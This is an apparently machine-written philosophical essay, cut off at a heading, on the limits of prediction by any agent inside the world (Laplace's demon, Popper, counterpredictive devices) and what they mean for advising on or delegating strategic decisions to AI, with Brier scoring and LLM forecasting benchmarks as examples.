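# Whether any machine can predict the future, and what that means for handing strategic decisions to AI

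## What it means to predict the future, and the argument in outline

Philosophers have asked since the early nineteenth century whether a powerful enough mind could work out everything that will ever happen. Several, and later some logicians and physicists, have answered that nothing inside the world could do it, however clever. The question now matters in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce forecasts, advise managers and officials, and carry out tasks with little supervision. If no machine can foresee the future, perhaps no machine should make the decisions that depend on foreseeing it. Whether that follows depends largely on what "predict" means, because the word covers several quite different achievements.

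### Laplace's demon

Discussions of the subject usually start from a passage in *Essay on probabilities*, which the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace developed from a 1795 lecture. He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and that can analyse all of it. To this intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

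Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon's intelligence, and that astronomy gave only a feeble idea of it. His main example was the comet that Edmond Halley identified as the one seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682. Halley predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then did the immense calculation of how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would come closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace considered this prediction verified. In his view, a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and only our ignorance makes it look different. The passage comes at the front of a book about probability because people, unlike the demon, have only partial knowledge and so need probabilities.

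The passage combines two ideas, determinism and predictability, that philosophers have since separated. Determinism means that the laws of nature and the full state of the world at one time fix every later state. Predictability means that some predictor could work out a future event before it happens. Unlike determinism, predictability depends on who is predicting, from where and with what, as well as on the world. The philosopher Karl Popper still defined determinism in terms of predictability in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* treats this as a mistake and holds that, for humans and other finite agents in the world, the two are "simply not logically connected at all".

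Determinism and predictability can each exist without the other. A world may follow strict laws even though nobody in it can collect the facts needed to make predictions from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who notices a bright blue star at night and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the whole solar system a month earlier did not determine her decision, because the starlight was still outside it. Determining it would require the state of everything within a light-month of her at that time. The same entry also describes a world that follows strict laws except that, about once in a thousand years, a particle appears somewhere in a vast region of space. Determinism is false in that world, yet its astronomers could publish eclipse tables about as good as ours.

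### Predictors inside and outside the world

An external predictor is an imagined one outside the world, whose forecasts affect nothing in it. If determinism is true, such a predictor could in principle calculate everything, since every later state follows from the laws and the starting state. An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts, so its measurements, memory and forecasts are events in that world. Every known forecaster is embedded, whether it is a person, a weather service's supercomputer or a language model.

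In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) places Laplace's intelligence inside the universe it predicts. Ismael calls any part of the universe that can predict all future events from knowledge of the past a "natural oracle", whether it is a human, a computer or a demon. Ismael argues that determinism does not imply that a natural oracle could exist, although it seems to. One reason is that the oracle would need to know the full state of the world. For any list of past events, the laws of Newtonian physics allow a universe that contains all of those events and also another object whose gravity changes what happens next. The listed events therefore determine the future only together with the fact that the list is complete. A predictor inside the universe could collect facts forever without being able to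 know that its list was complete.

Size is another obstacle. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, observed that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information. An embedded predictor's forecast may also change what it predicts, a problem that an external predictor never has.

These obstacles differ in kind from the ones that held Clairaut back. He lacked time and computing power, and a modern computer could easily do his comet calculation. Ismael calls such limits contingent, because actual predictors know too little about the past and make mistakes in calculation, but they don't have to. An in-principle limit is one that no amount of data, computing power or intelligence can remove. The difference matters for AI because better machines keep reducing the contingent limits, so only an in-principle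 limit can show that *no* AI, however advanced, can do something.

### Kinds of forecast

A natural oracle would deliver complete prediction, meaning every future event in every detail. Almost everyone who consults a forecast wants only useful prediction, which means knowing enough about one matter to choose better. Meteorologists make a similar distinction. The guide to checking forecasts by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research of the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, separates a forecast's quality, how well it matches what happened, from its value, how much it helps someone decide. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and hardly any value. A computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts each storm in the wrong spot scores badly on most standard measures of quality, but may be very valuable to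 the person writing the public forecast.

Forecasts also differ in form, the simplest being yes or no. The WMO guide works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which the forecaster is right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it rained on only 105 days that year, so a forecaster who said "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

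A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event instead of saying whether it will happen. This is a weaker claim, and it is harder to check. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, nobody can tell from that day alone whether the forecast was bad, so checking such forecasts requires a whole set of them.

A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if someone takes a stated action or a stated condition holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, Popper thought this was the normal form of prediction in science: "If X takes place, then Y will take place." An unconditional forecast, such as the date of an eclipse, comes from combining conditional forecasts with the information that their conditions hold. Decision-makers mostly want the conditional form. For example, a company deciding whether to build a factory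 wants one forecast of its profits in ten years if it builds and another if it does not.

### Scoring probabilities: the Brier score

The usual yardstick for probabilistic forecasts comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between each stated probability and the outcome, squaring it, and averaging over all the forecasts. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first one happens:

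| Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 (happened) | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0 (did not happen) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0 (did not happen) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Rounding the same three forecasts to certainty (100%, 100%, 0%) would have given a score of 0.33, worse than saying 50% every time, because squaring penalizes a confident mistake heavily.

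It also makes honesty the best policy, which was Brier's aim. Weather forecasters had a habit of "playing the system", choosing forecasts that would score well over forecasts they believed. Say a forecaster believes that rain has probability *p* but announces *f*. The score the forecaster should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the announcement. The term (*f* − *p*)² is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by announcing the real belief.

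A Brier score, where lower is better, means little without something to compare it to. In Brier's own example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained 30% of the time, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so these two figures are twice what the modern version gives.) Low scores are also easy to get when events are rare. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always says 1% scores about 0.01 without showing any skill at telling one case from another.

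### Strategic decisions, advice and delegation

A strategic decision sets long-term direction, has high stakes, is rarely repeated, draws reactions from rivals and is hard to reverse. A supermarket company's decision to open stores in a new country meets all these criteria. Its nightly milk order is not strategic, because it is repeated every day, competitors ignore it, and a mistake affects only a few cartons.

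Management scholars define strategic decisions somewhat differently. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *Special Issue Introduction*, resist the idea that "strategic" just means "important". Their companion essay, *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, defines a decision as strategic when it is interdependent with the organisation's other current decisions, with those of other economic actors, and with earlier or later decisions. Eric Van den Steen, in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others, and studies how commitment, irreversibility and uncertainty affect how strategic a decision is. Rarity is the most debatable item on the list. Leiblein and colleagues describe a classification by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that allows for strategic choices that firms make repeatedly.

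An AI system can advise on a strategic decision by supplying forecasts, options or a recommendation, while a person decides. It can also be given the authority to decide, which is called delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly defines delegation as an allocation of tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose AI advisors, also distinguishes choosing an advisor to consult from authorizing it to act.

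The line between advising and deciding is less clear in practice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept the final say. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers, uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A board that chooses among three options from an AI system has formal authority, but it doesn't vote on any option the system left out.

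### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case against handing strategic decisions to AI looks like this:

1. No agent inside the world can predict its future.
2. An AI is such an agent.
3. So no AI can predict the future.
4. Good strategic decisions require prediction.
5. So strategic decisions should not be handed to AI.

Most of the philosophical argument concerns step 1, which its defenders support on separate grounds. Popper argued that no predictor, human or otherwise, can know today what it will only discover tomorrow. Other arguments rely on forecasts that become false once they are known, on mathematical proofs about any device that answers questions about the universe containing it, and on chaos, the growth of tiny measurement errors into large ones. Step 2 seems a smaller claim. An AI system is an embedded predictor because it runs on physical chips, takes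 in data from the world and sends its answers back into it.

The argument needs a single meaning of "predict" that makes both step 3 and step 4 true. In step 1 the word most naturally means complete prediction, which is what a natural oracle does, and that meaning carries over to step 3. "Prediction" in step 4 could mean the same thing, or it could mean something much weaker, such as giving a decent probability for each of a few outcomes under each of a few options. "The future" is also ambiguous, since it can mean everything that will happen or only the part that a decision depends on. "Handed to" in step 5 could cover asking for advice as well as delegating, and a reason against one isn't necessarily a reason against the other.

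Step 1 also applies to people, since they too are agents inside the world. If we replace "AI" with "human" in the other steps, the same argument concludes that strategic decisions should not be handed to humans. But someone has to make these decisions, and postponing them is also a decision. Anyone who accepts the five steps and still wants humans in charge therefore needs another premise, either that some limit on mach ​ine foresight does not apply to humans, or that people should keep these decisions for a reason other than foresight.

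## Why future knowledge cannot be known in advance

The best-known argument that nobody inside the world can predict its future starts from discovery. Popper put it in its most familiar form in July 1957, in a preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, whose Spanish edition is Popper's *La miseria del historicismo* (1972). "Historicism" was Popper's name for the view that the social sciences should aim mainly at predicting history, and can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath it. Karl Marx's prediction that capitalism would give way to socialism is the standard example. Popper thought the book itself had only shown that this approach bears no fruit. The preface added a refutation:

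1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded from this that there can be no theoretical history modelled on theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and limited resources of his day. This did not happen, because people later learned things about growing food, managing land and controlling population that Malthus had no way of knowing.

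Popper immediately added that the argument rules out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and that it does not rule out conditional forecasts. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that a precisely specified tax cut will bring growth of 2–3% over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. Nobody could make such a forecast for the next fifty years with any confidence.

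The argument therefore rules out prediction only to the extent that knowledge influences the matter in question. Antibiotics changed what people die of, but few discoveries would much change the number of forty-year-olds in a country ten years from now, which depends mostly on how many thirty-year-olds live there today. McDonough also notes that the premise about influence mentions human knowledge in general, while the premise about prediction concerns scientific knowledge. If practical skill or political understanding also affects history, Popper needs to show that those are unpredictable too.

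### Whether the key premise is true only by definition

Popper considered the premise about prediction decisive and found it convincing in itself. If knowledge grows at all, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", in the English wording quoted by the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* The post gives the internet as an example. If anyone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

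Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* treats this argument as a trick with words. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later but do not know now, so by definition nobody knows any of it now. The essay compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because it is impossible to know the answers to questions you don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students don't know the answers to.

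The objection correctly shows that Popper did not refute historicism by logic alone. His sentence begins with an "if", and only experience can show that knowledge will keep growing in ways that nobody foresees. But experience does show this, and the essay that raises the objection accepts that history will probably depend on things we don't know now.

A more serious objection to Popper's argument is that "anticipate" could include expecting something without being certain of it. According to Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, Popper meant by the growth of knowledge that scientists come to accept theories they now don't accept or have never heard of. For many future discoveries, the theory already exists and only the evidence is missing. Somebody with conclusive reasons to expect that tomorrow's tests will support a theory has conclusive reasons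 to accept it today, so Popper's argument holds for certain knowledge but not for estimates of how likely the tests are to support the theory.

Suppose a researcher gives a new drug a 60% chance of working. A planned trial will either raise that figure to 95% or lower it to 10%. For the researcher's beliefs to be consistent, the chance *x* of the encouraging result must satisfy

0.95*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*) = 0.60,

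which makes *x* about 59%. The researcher can say today, with a definite probability for each case, what the state of knowledge will be after the trial, but not which case will occur. This works for any discovery whose possible outcomes somebody can list. It fails for discoveries that need a concept nobody has yet, because there is nothing to attach a probability to, and the internet in 1957 was nearer to that kind.

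### Why a machine that simulates itself finishes too late

Popper accepted that the sentence about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof, and offered one separately. It shows that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper first worked this out in a two-part 1950 paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". By 1957 he was no longer satisfied with the paper, and he reworked the proof for *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s and published in 1982.

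According to Baczyński, Popper replaced Laplace's demon with a machine inside the physical world, because no one can test whether a being that knows everything with perfect accuracy could exist. The machine measures its surroundings with finite accuracy and has to predict events in a limited, sufficiently isolated system to a chosen finite accuracy. Popper defined "scientific determinism" as the claim that for every such prediction task, someone could build a machine to do it. To refute this claim, he needed only one task that no machine could do, and he chose the task of predicting the machine's own future.

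Take a computer that starts at noon and has to work out what it will print at one o'clock. Suppose it goes about this by simulating itself:

1. It needs a full description of its own state at noon, including its memory and its program. Reading this in takes some time, say *d* seconds.
2. It then runs the description forward. What it will be doing between noon and one o'clock is this very calculation, so the simulated computer also has to read a description of itself and run it forward, and so on.
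3. The real computer has to go through everything its simulated copy goes through. Each simulated second therefore takes *c* real seconds, where *c* is at least 1.
4. The simulation reaches one o'clock after *d* + 3,600*c* seconds, which is always more than an hour.

If the computer takes a minute to read the description and then runs the simulation at full speed, the answer comes at 1:01. By then, in Popper's terms, the prediction has become a retrodiction, a statement about something that has already happened. A faster computer doesn't help, because the computer it has to simulate is faster too.

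Baczyński repeats an example from *The Open Universe* in which someone draws a plan of the room they are sitting in. The plan has to show everything in the room, including itself and the hand drawing it. Every stroke adds something the plan does not yet show, so the plan is never finished.

The third step is the weak point, because machines can often predict their own behaviour without simulating it. A digital clock could calculate what it will show at one o'clock, since its behaviour follows a simple rule. Popper has to reply that a computer can't predict its results this way. If it has a quick way to work out what its answer to a problem will be, then once it has done so it already has the answer, which is no longer a future result. The proof is strongest for calculations whose outcome nobody can get with less computation than it takes to do them.

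In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) are less convinced by the 1950 paper, in which they count three arguments. Two are, roughly, that a predictor cannot describe its own describing and that it cannot hold enough information about itself. Rummens and Cuypers call these epistemic limits, meaning limits on what a predictor can measure, store and compute, and they look for an obstacle that would remain even for a predictor without any such limits. That is reasonable in a debate about determinism, but it matters less for AI, because any computer that anyone builds will be finite, and adding speed or memory also gives it more of itself to describe.

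### What Gödel's theorem adds

The other 1950 argument is meant to hold regardless of limits on time and memory. It uses the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In Rummens and Cuypers' summary, a computer has to predict today whether it will later be able to determine if the information it then holds is consistent. Gödel's theorem makes the later question undecidable for the computer. Popper inferred that today's question, which is about a future physical event in the computer, is also undecidable for it, and if he was right, even an infinitely fast computer could not answer it.

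Rummens and Cuypers reply that the computer need not process the later question at all. An engineer can build one that prints an error message whenever it is given a question in pure mathematics, and it is then easy to predict today that it will print that message. This change makes the machine less capable and more predictable, so it no longer serves as the supposed counterexample.

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, is more favourable to Popper, but also makes the argument depend on whether Gödel's theorem applies to physical predictors. Takács prefers Victor Gijsbers's 2023 argument, which uses Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, proves a more general limit for physical computers. All of these proofs show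 that no machine can succeed in *every* case, and the cases where a machine fails are usually ones built to make it fail, so an official who wants to know whether a malaria vaccine will arrive within ten years learns very little from them.

### From one machine to history

Even if the proof succeeds and no predictor can foresee its own results, another predictor might foresee them. A mathematics teacher often knows the result of a student's calculation an hour before the student does, and a powerful computer could predict a weaker one's result by running the same calculation faster. Popper anticipated this objection and extended the proof to "societies" of predictors that predict one another. If the teacher and the student count as one system, that system already had the result when the student began, so it did not predict its own future knowledge. Popper concluded that no society can predict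 its own future states of knowledge.

Takács, following Popper, also argues that once a predictor affects the thing it predicts, that thing's behaviour depends partly on the predictor's own behaviour, so the predictor has to predict itself too. Only a predictor that doesn't affect what it predicts avoids this problem.

The extension to societies saves the proof but changes what it means for people. The extended proof shows only that humans and AI systems together can't know in advance what they will jointly discover. An AI system could still know what human scientists will find out over the next ten years, as long as it has found it out first. The proof therefore limits a human researcher's foresight, but it may hardly limit a much more advanced machine's ability to predict what human scientists will discover. The machine still can't know its own next discovery in advance, just as we can't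 know ours.

The philosopher Anthony O'Hear found a wider gap. According to Baczyński, O'Hear objects that the proof shows only that a predictor has difficulty describing and predicting itself, not that it has difficulty predicting the rest of the world. A determinist could exclude self-describing tasks and still claim that everything else is predictable. Popper can answer that the two cannot be cleanly separated, because a predictor acts on its surroundings. If it cannot predict its own results, it cannot predict what it will do with them, and so cannot predict some of the changes around it.

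That answer is fair for a scientist whose discovery remakes an industry, but it doesn't fully support Popper's conclusion. The proof establishes at most that every predictor will fail to predict some of its own future results, which is weaker than failing to predict any of them. "Nobody can predict the future course of history" follows only if the results they miss include the discoveries that matter most. Predictors have often missed those discoveries, as Malthus did, but the evidence for this comes from the history of science rather than from the proof.

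Baczyński also reports W. B. Gallie's objection that the proof does not refute determinism, because determinism never guaranteed predictability. Popper agreed, and replied that he had refuted only the version of determinism that promises predictions made from inside the world, which is the version that matters to anyone making a decision.

### Dating an advance without knowing how it will happen

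A person can know that a discovery is coming, or roughly when, without knowing what it will consist of. The Mises Wire essay mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Popper's argument is about the content of a discovery. Malthus would have predicted much better if he had known only when new farming methods would arrive, or even just that harvests would grow faster than the population. That trend alone would have been enough for him to drop his prediction of famine, whatever methods farmers turned out to use.

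A recent forecast estimates when AI will predict events as accurately as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) give probabilities for future events, with 500 new yes-or-no questions in each round. It compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had scored 0.131. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the 0.020 gap in about fifteen months. The paper's trend line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with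 a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity, within the forecast's interval and a few months before its central date. The forecasters did not need to know which training methods or model designs would produce the improvement. Their forecast was partly a response to a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who had given AI 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had given it one or two. It was also useful, because an organisation planning to hire forecasters would have wanted to know which of them was closer.

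This is a prediction of the growth of knowledge by a rational method, which Popper calls impossible in his second premise. Either the premise is false or it must mean only that nobody can predict the *content* of new knowledge. Popper's own argument surely supports the narrower reading. But that reading also narrows his conclusion, because knowledge influences history partly through quantities such as crop yields, costs and accuracy scores, which people can extrapolate without knowing the knowledge behind them.

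One success should not make anyone too confident in trend lines. The interval was more than two years wide for an event about a year away. Bastani and colleagues warned that the last stretch might be the hardest, and that superforecasters might improve too, perhaps with help from AI. Their separate projections for the two halves of the test gave June 2026 for questions generated from data series and March 2026 for questions from prediction markets, both earlier than the date for the whole test. The trend line also gave a date for reaching a score, with much less information about which ability would produce it. On market questions the models could see the market's own forecast, and several copied it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market figures in its prompt.

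Trends have a further weakness, which Popper discussed at length in the body of *The Poverty of Historicism*. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. A defender of Marx could reply that every theory assumes normal conditions. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen for a version of this reply: if a meteor destroyed human society, that would not disprove a theory about how societies normally develop. The defence works for meteors but not for discoveries, because new knowledge is part of the normal conditions in any society that does science. A theory that treats new knowledge as an accident leaves out one of the main things it was supposed to predict.

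### Whether machines that make discoveries shorten the horizon

If unforeseen discoveries make forecasts fail, forecasts should fail sooner when there are more such discoveries. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, make the broader argument that the universe as a whole is becoming less predictable. They say that technology lets intentional action affect more of the universe, and that the parts it can affect are harder to predict than the parts it can't.

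Ćirković and Walker's main example is Halley's comet, whose return impressed Laplace. In 1945 astronomers could forecast the comet's closest approach to the Sun in February 1986, forty-one years ahead. In 2020 they could forecast its next one, in July 2061, equally far ahead and with better instruments and theories. Ćirković and Walker nevertheless think we should have less confidence in the newer forecast, because by 2061 many governments and companies will probably be able to knock the comet off course. They also imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions, which might do it for fun.

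Climate change is a more persuasive example because it doesn't require an invented society. Projections of warming by 2100 vary less between physical models than between scenarios of what people will do, such as whether countries cooperate or turn to nationalism. The five standard scenarios come with no estimate of how likely each one is.

The premise about intentional action is open to doubt, since people often use control to make things more predictable. A heated room has a steadier temperature than the street outside, and a dam evens out a river's flow. The 2061 forecast is less secure because several parties could interfere with the comet for reasons nobody can foresee. If a single agency were responsible for keeping the comet on its present path, the forecast might be safer than it was in 1945. The number of independent actors and the novelty of what they can do seem to matter more than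 intention itself.

Ćirković and Walker concede that their conclusion would fail if social science became much more predictive, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. They think this improbable, mainly because technology shapes society and nobody can predict with any precision how technology will develop. That reason is Popper's second premise, so their larger argument is no stronger than his and is subject to the same exception for trends.

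AI therefore both helps and hinders forecasting, and a rough calculation illustrates the balance. Suppose that discoveries that could overturn a certain kind of forecast arrive at random, on average once every twenty years. Such a forecast has an even chance of surviving for about fourteen years. If machines make these discoveries arrive four times as fast, that falls to three and a half years. Forecasters could restore the fourteen years by anticipating three in four of these discoveries well enough to allow for them. They might manage that where progress follows a smooth trend, as it did on ForecastBench, but are unlikely to where each discovery depends on a new idea.

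Faster discovery also affects some forecasts far more than others. If an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians had expected to stay open for another fifty years, their forecasts of when it would be proved are immediately wrong. Most other forecasts, such as those of next year's wheat price, remain as accurate as before until someone finds a practical use for the proof. If the theorem affects the security of encryption, that could take a few weeks, and a bank's twenty-year plan for protecting its records may be out of date before the bank learns of the theorem.

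## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts can fail because the forecaster lacks a piece of knowledge, as with unforeseen discoveries. But even a forecaster with all the relevant knowledge can be wrong, because someone may hear the forecast and react to it.

Imagine a box that will turn on either a red light or a green light at noon. Before then, a predictor has to type in a forecast of which it will be. If the forecast is "green", the box lights red, and if the forecast is "red", it lights green. A device that receives a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite is called a counterpredictive device. It needs no free will or intelligence. Ismael points out that an engineer could make one from any system that computes a function with two possible values.

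Suppose the world is deterministic and the predictor has unlimited computing speed and a full description of the box's wiring, the laws of physics and the position of every particle. Its only constraint is that it must type its forecast at 11:59. Rummens and Cuypers write *P* for the forecast and *A* for what the box does. The predictor succeeds if *P* = *A*, but the wiring ensures that *A* = not-*P*. Success would therefore require *P* = not-*P*, which neither colour satisfies.

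More data would not help, because the predictor can already work out exactly what will happen. Suppose its designers have set it to type "red" whenever it finds no correct answer. At 11:58 it can work out that it will type "red" and that the box will light green. But it still can't type a correct forecast, because typing "green" would make the box light red. More speed would not help either, because the box waits for the forecast and reverses it, so there is no calculation that the predictor could finish first.

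Everyone else can predict the box easily. A bystander who sees the predictor type "red" knows a minute in advance that the green light will come on. Even the predictor can publish a correct conditional forecast, "if I type 'red', the box will light green". It fails only when it has to type its forecast of the colour into the box.

### Out-calculating an opponent

The modern debate began when *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) made the more ambitious claim that some choices cannot be predicted even in secret. Scriven started from forecasts that defeat themselves once people hear them, then considered forecasts that nobody announces. He imagined a person who badly wants to avoid being predicted, has the same information as the predictor and can repeat the predictor's reasoning. If that information implied a particular choice, this person would work it out and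 choose something else, so true information cannot imply any choice. The predictor then has no forecast to keep secret. As Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He thought the proof applied equally to computers.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson observed that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the avoider can both do enough calculation to finish. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculations, while the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculations, including those about the avoider. The more calculation either does, the more the other needs, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept that both could finish. If only the predictor finishes, it predicts correctly, but if it doesn't finish, it can only guess.

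David Lewis and Jane Richardson conceded that for any predictor there could be an avoider it cannot predict, but Scriven's argument needed a single avoider that no possible predictor could predict. Their objection seems right, and it weakens the hope of outthinking a machine. If a negotiator tries to surprise an AI system by working out what it expects, the outcome may depend on which of them has more computing power.

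The negotiator also has an easy alternative, which Scriven described too, of choosing at random. If there are *n* options, even the best predictor then has only a 1/*n* chance of being right, provided that it cannot predict the random choice. Quantum devices can supply randomness that is unpredictable in principle, on the usual view of quantum physics. But someone who chooses at random can't also choose the best option, so the method is better suited to deciding whether to bluff in poker than to deciding where to build a factory.

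The box does not need to compete with the predictor, because the predictor has to give it the forecast. Some critics replied that an infinitely fast predictor could wait until a slower opponent no longer had time to react. Rummens and Cuypers answer that a forecast made an instant before the event hardly counts as one. They therefore fix the time of the forecast and leave a gap after it. A gap of one minute is enough for even a very slow box to make any predictor's forecast wrong.

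### Why no correct forecast is possible

Takács writes that, in Rummens and Cuypers' account, the paradox arises only if the predictor is embedded in the world, the system it predicts learns the forecast, and that system responds by doing the opposite.

Their explanation is that a forecast made inside the world is a physical event. The laws and the starting state already fix both what the predictor will type and what the box will do. Requiring the two to match adds a condition that nothing guarantees the world will meet. An external predictor isn't subject to that condition. It can see that the embedded predictor will type "red" and the box will light green, and write down "green" where the box can't read it.

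Ismael instead attributes the failure to limits on the predictor's knowledge. No predictor inside the world can know that its list of facts is complete, and something missing from the list could change what the box does.

An example in Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* challenges this explanation. A predictor in a Newtonian universe has collected every relevant fact and guesses that nothing is missing. If the guess is true, the predictor has the right state and the right laws and calculates correctly, but it still fails when it reveals its answer to the box. If a predictor can fail with complete and correct information, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

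Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, see no need to deny that a perfect predictor could exist. They compare the paradox to a person who says, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow", and adds that the listener will hear this and choose not to have eggs. The statement is contradictory whether or not the speaker is omniscient. On this view, a perfect predictor and a working contrary box could both exist, but the box could never receive a correct forecast and defy it.

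Dorst accepts that the arrangement is logically impossible and that there may be nothing more to say, but would still prefer an explanation if one exists. Mathematicians do the same when they have proved a theorem but look for another proof that shows why it is true. Dorst's explanation relies on a view named after David Hume, in which laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens. On this view, what the box does at noon helps determine what the laws are, so the predictor could not have used the true laws to reach a false forecast. A serious drawback is that Dorst must also hold that facts about the future do not exist yet.

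The philosopher Victor Gijsbers attributes the impossibility to computation. According to Takács, he compares the paradox to Turing's halting problem, in which a program runs a supposedly perfect checker to predict whether it will stop, then does the opposite. If the predictor's method can be run within the universe, something there can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. Even a predictor outside the universe would fail if it relied on that method, so in Gijsbers's view the paradox doesn't require the predictor to be part of the universe or to reveal its prediction. Takács also reports Rummens's reply that this is a formal construction with no bearing on human agents.

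Takács, like Popper, reduces the whole problem to self-prediction. In the argument, a man called Peter has a deterministic brain. A computer uses the state of his brain to calculate what he will decide, and Peter reads the forecast on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the forecast is no longer based on the state that will produce his decision. The computer can make a new forecast that allows for this change, but reading the new forecast changes his brain again.

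This shows that Peter's forecast can become outdated, but it may still come true. A man who reads that he will help his neighbour mend a shed may still think it a good idea. Rummens and Cuypers describe a fatalist who always fulfils any forecast revealed to him. The equation then becomes *P* = *P*, and every forecast is correct. They expect the equation generally to have no solution when the action depends on the forecast, and treat the fatalist as an exception. That may be true of arbitrary machines, but economists have found that solutions are common when a forecast concerns a quantity and people react to it gradually.

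The dispute about explanations matters more for the philosophy of physics than for forecasting. All sides agree that the predictor fails against the box, even with more knowledge or computing power.

### What a secret forecast escapes

The box depends on the forecast being known, so keeping the forecast secret defeats it. In an example from Takács, a predictor writes down that Jacob will vote for the Democrats and mails the note so that it arrives after the vote, which means Jacob can't see the forecast in time to defy it. Secrecy doesn't help against Scriven's avoider, who can work out the forecast without being told, but few people have the information and computing power to do that.

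A forecast is harder to keep secret once somebody uses it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The agent doesn't announce a forecast, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven concludes that someone in a conflict who can secretly predict an opponent's moves should save that information for a very large gain, because using it reveals it.

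An AI adviser can forecast what a company's rival will do without the rival finding out, at least until the company acts. But when it forecasts the company's own decision, the managers who hear the forecast are the ones deciding. If it tells them that they will choose the cheaper supplier, they may react by choosing a different one.

Astronomers can ignore their own influence on what they predict. In Rummens and Cuypers' example, the mass of the equipment that calculates Jupiter's orbit pulls on Jupiter, but too weakly to matter. Ismael similarly thinks that forecasters can ignore their influence on tides in New Zealand, but not on elections or share prices.

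### When a public forecast can still come true

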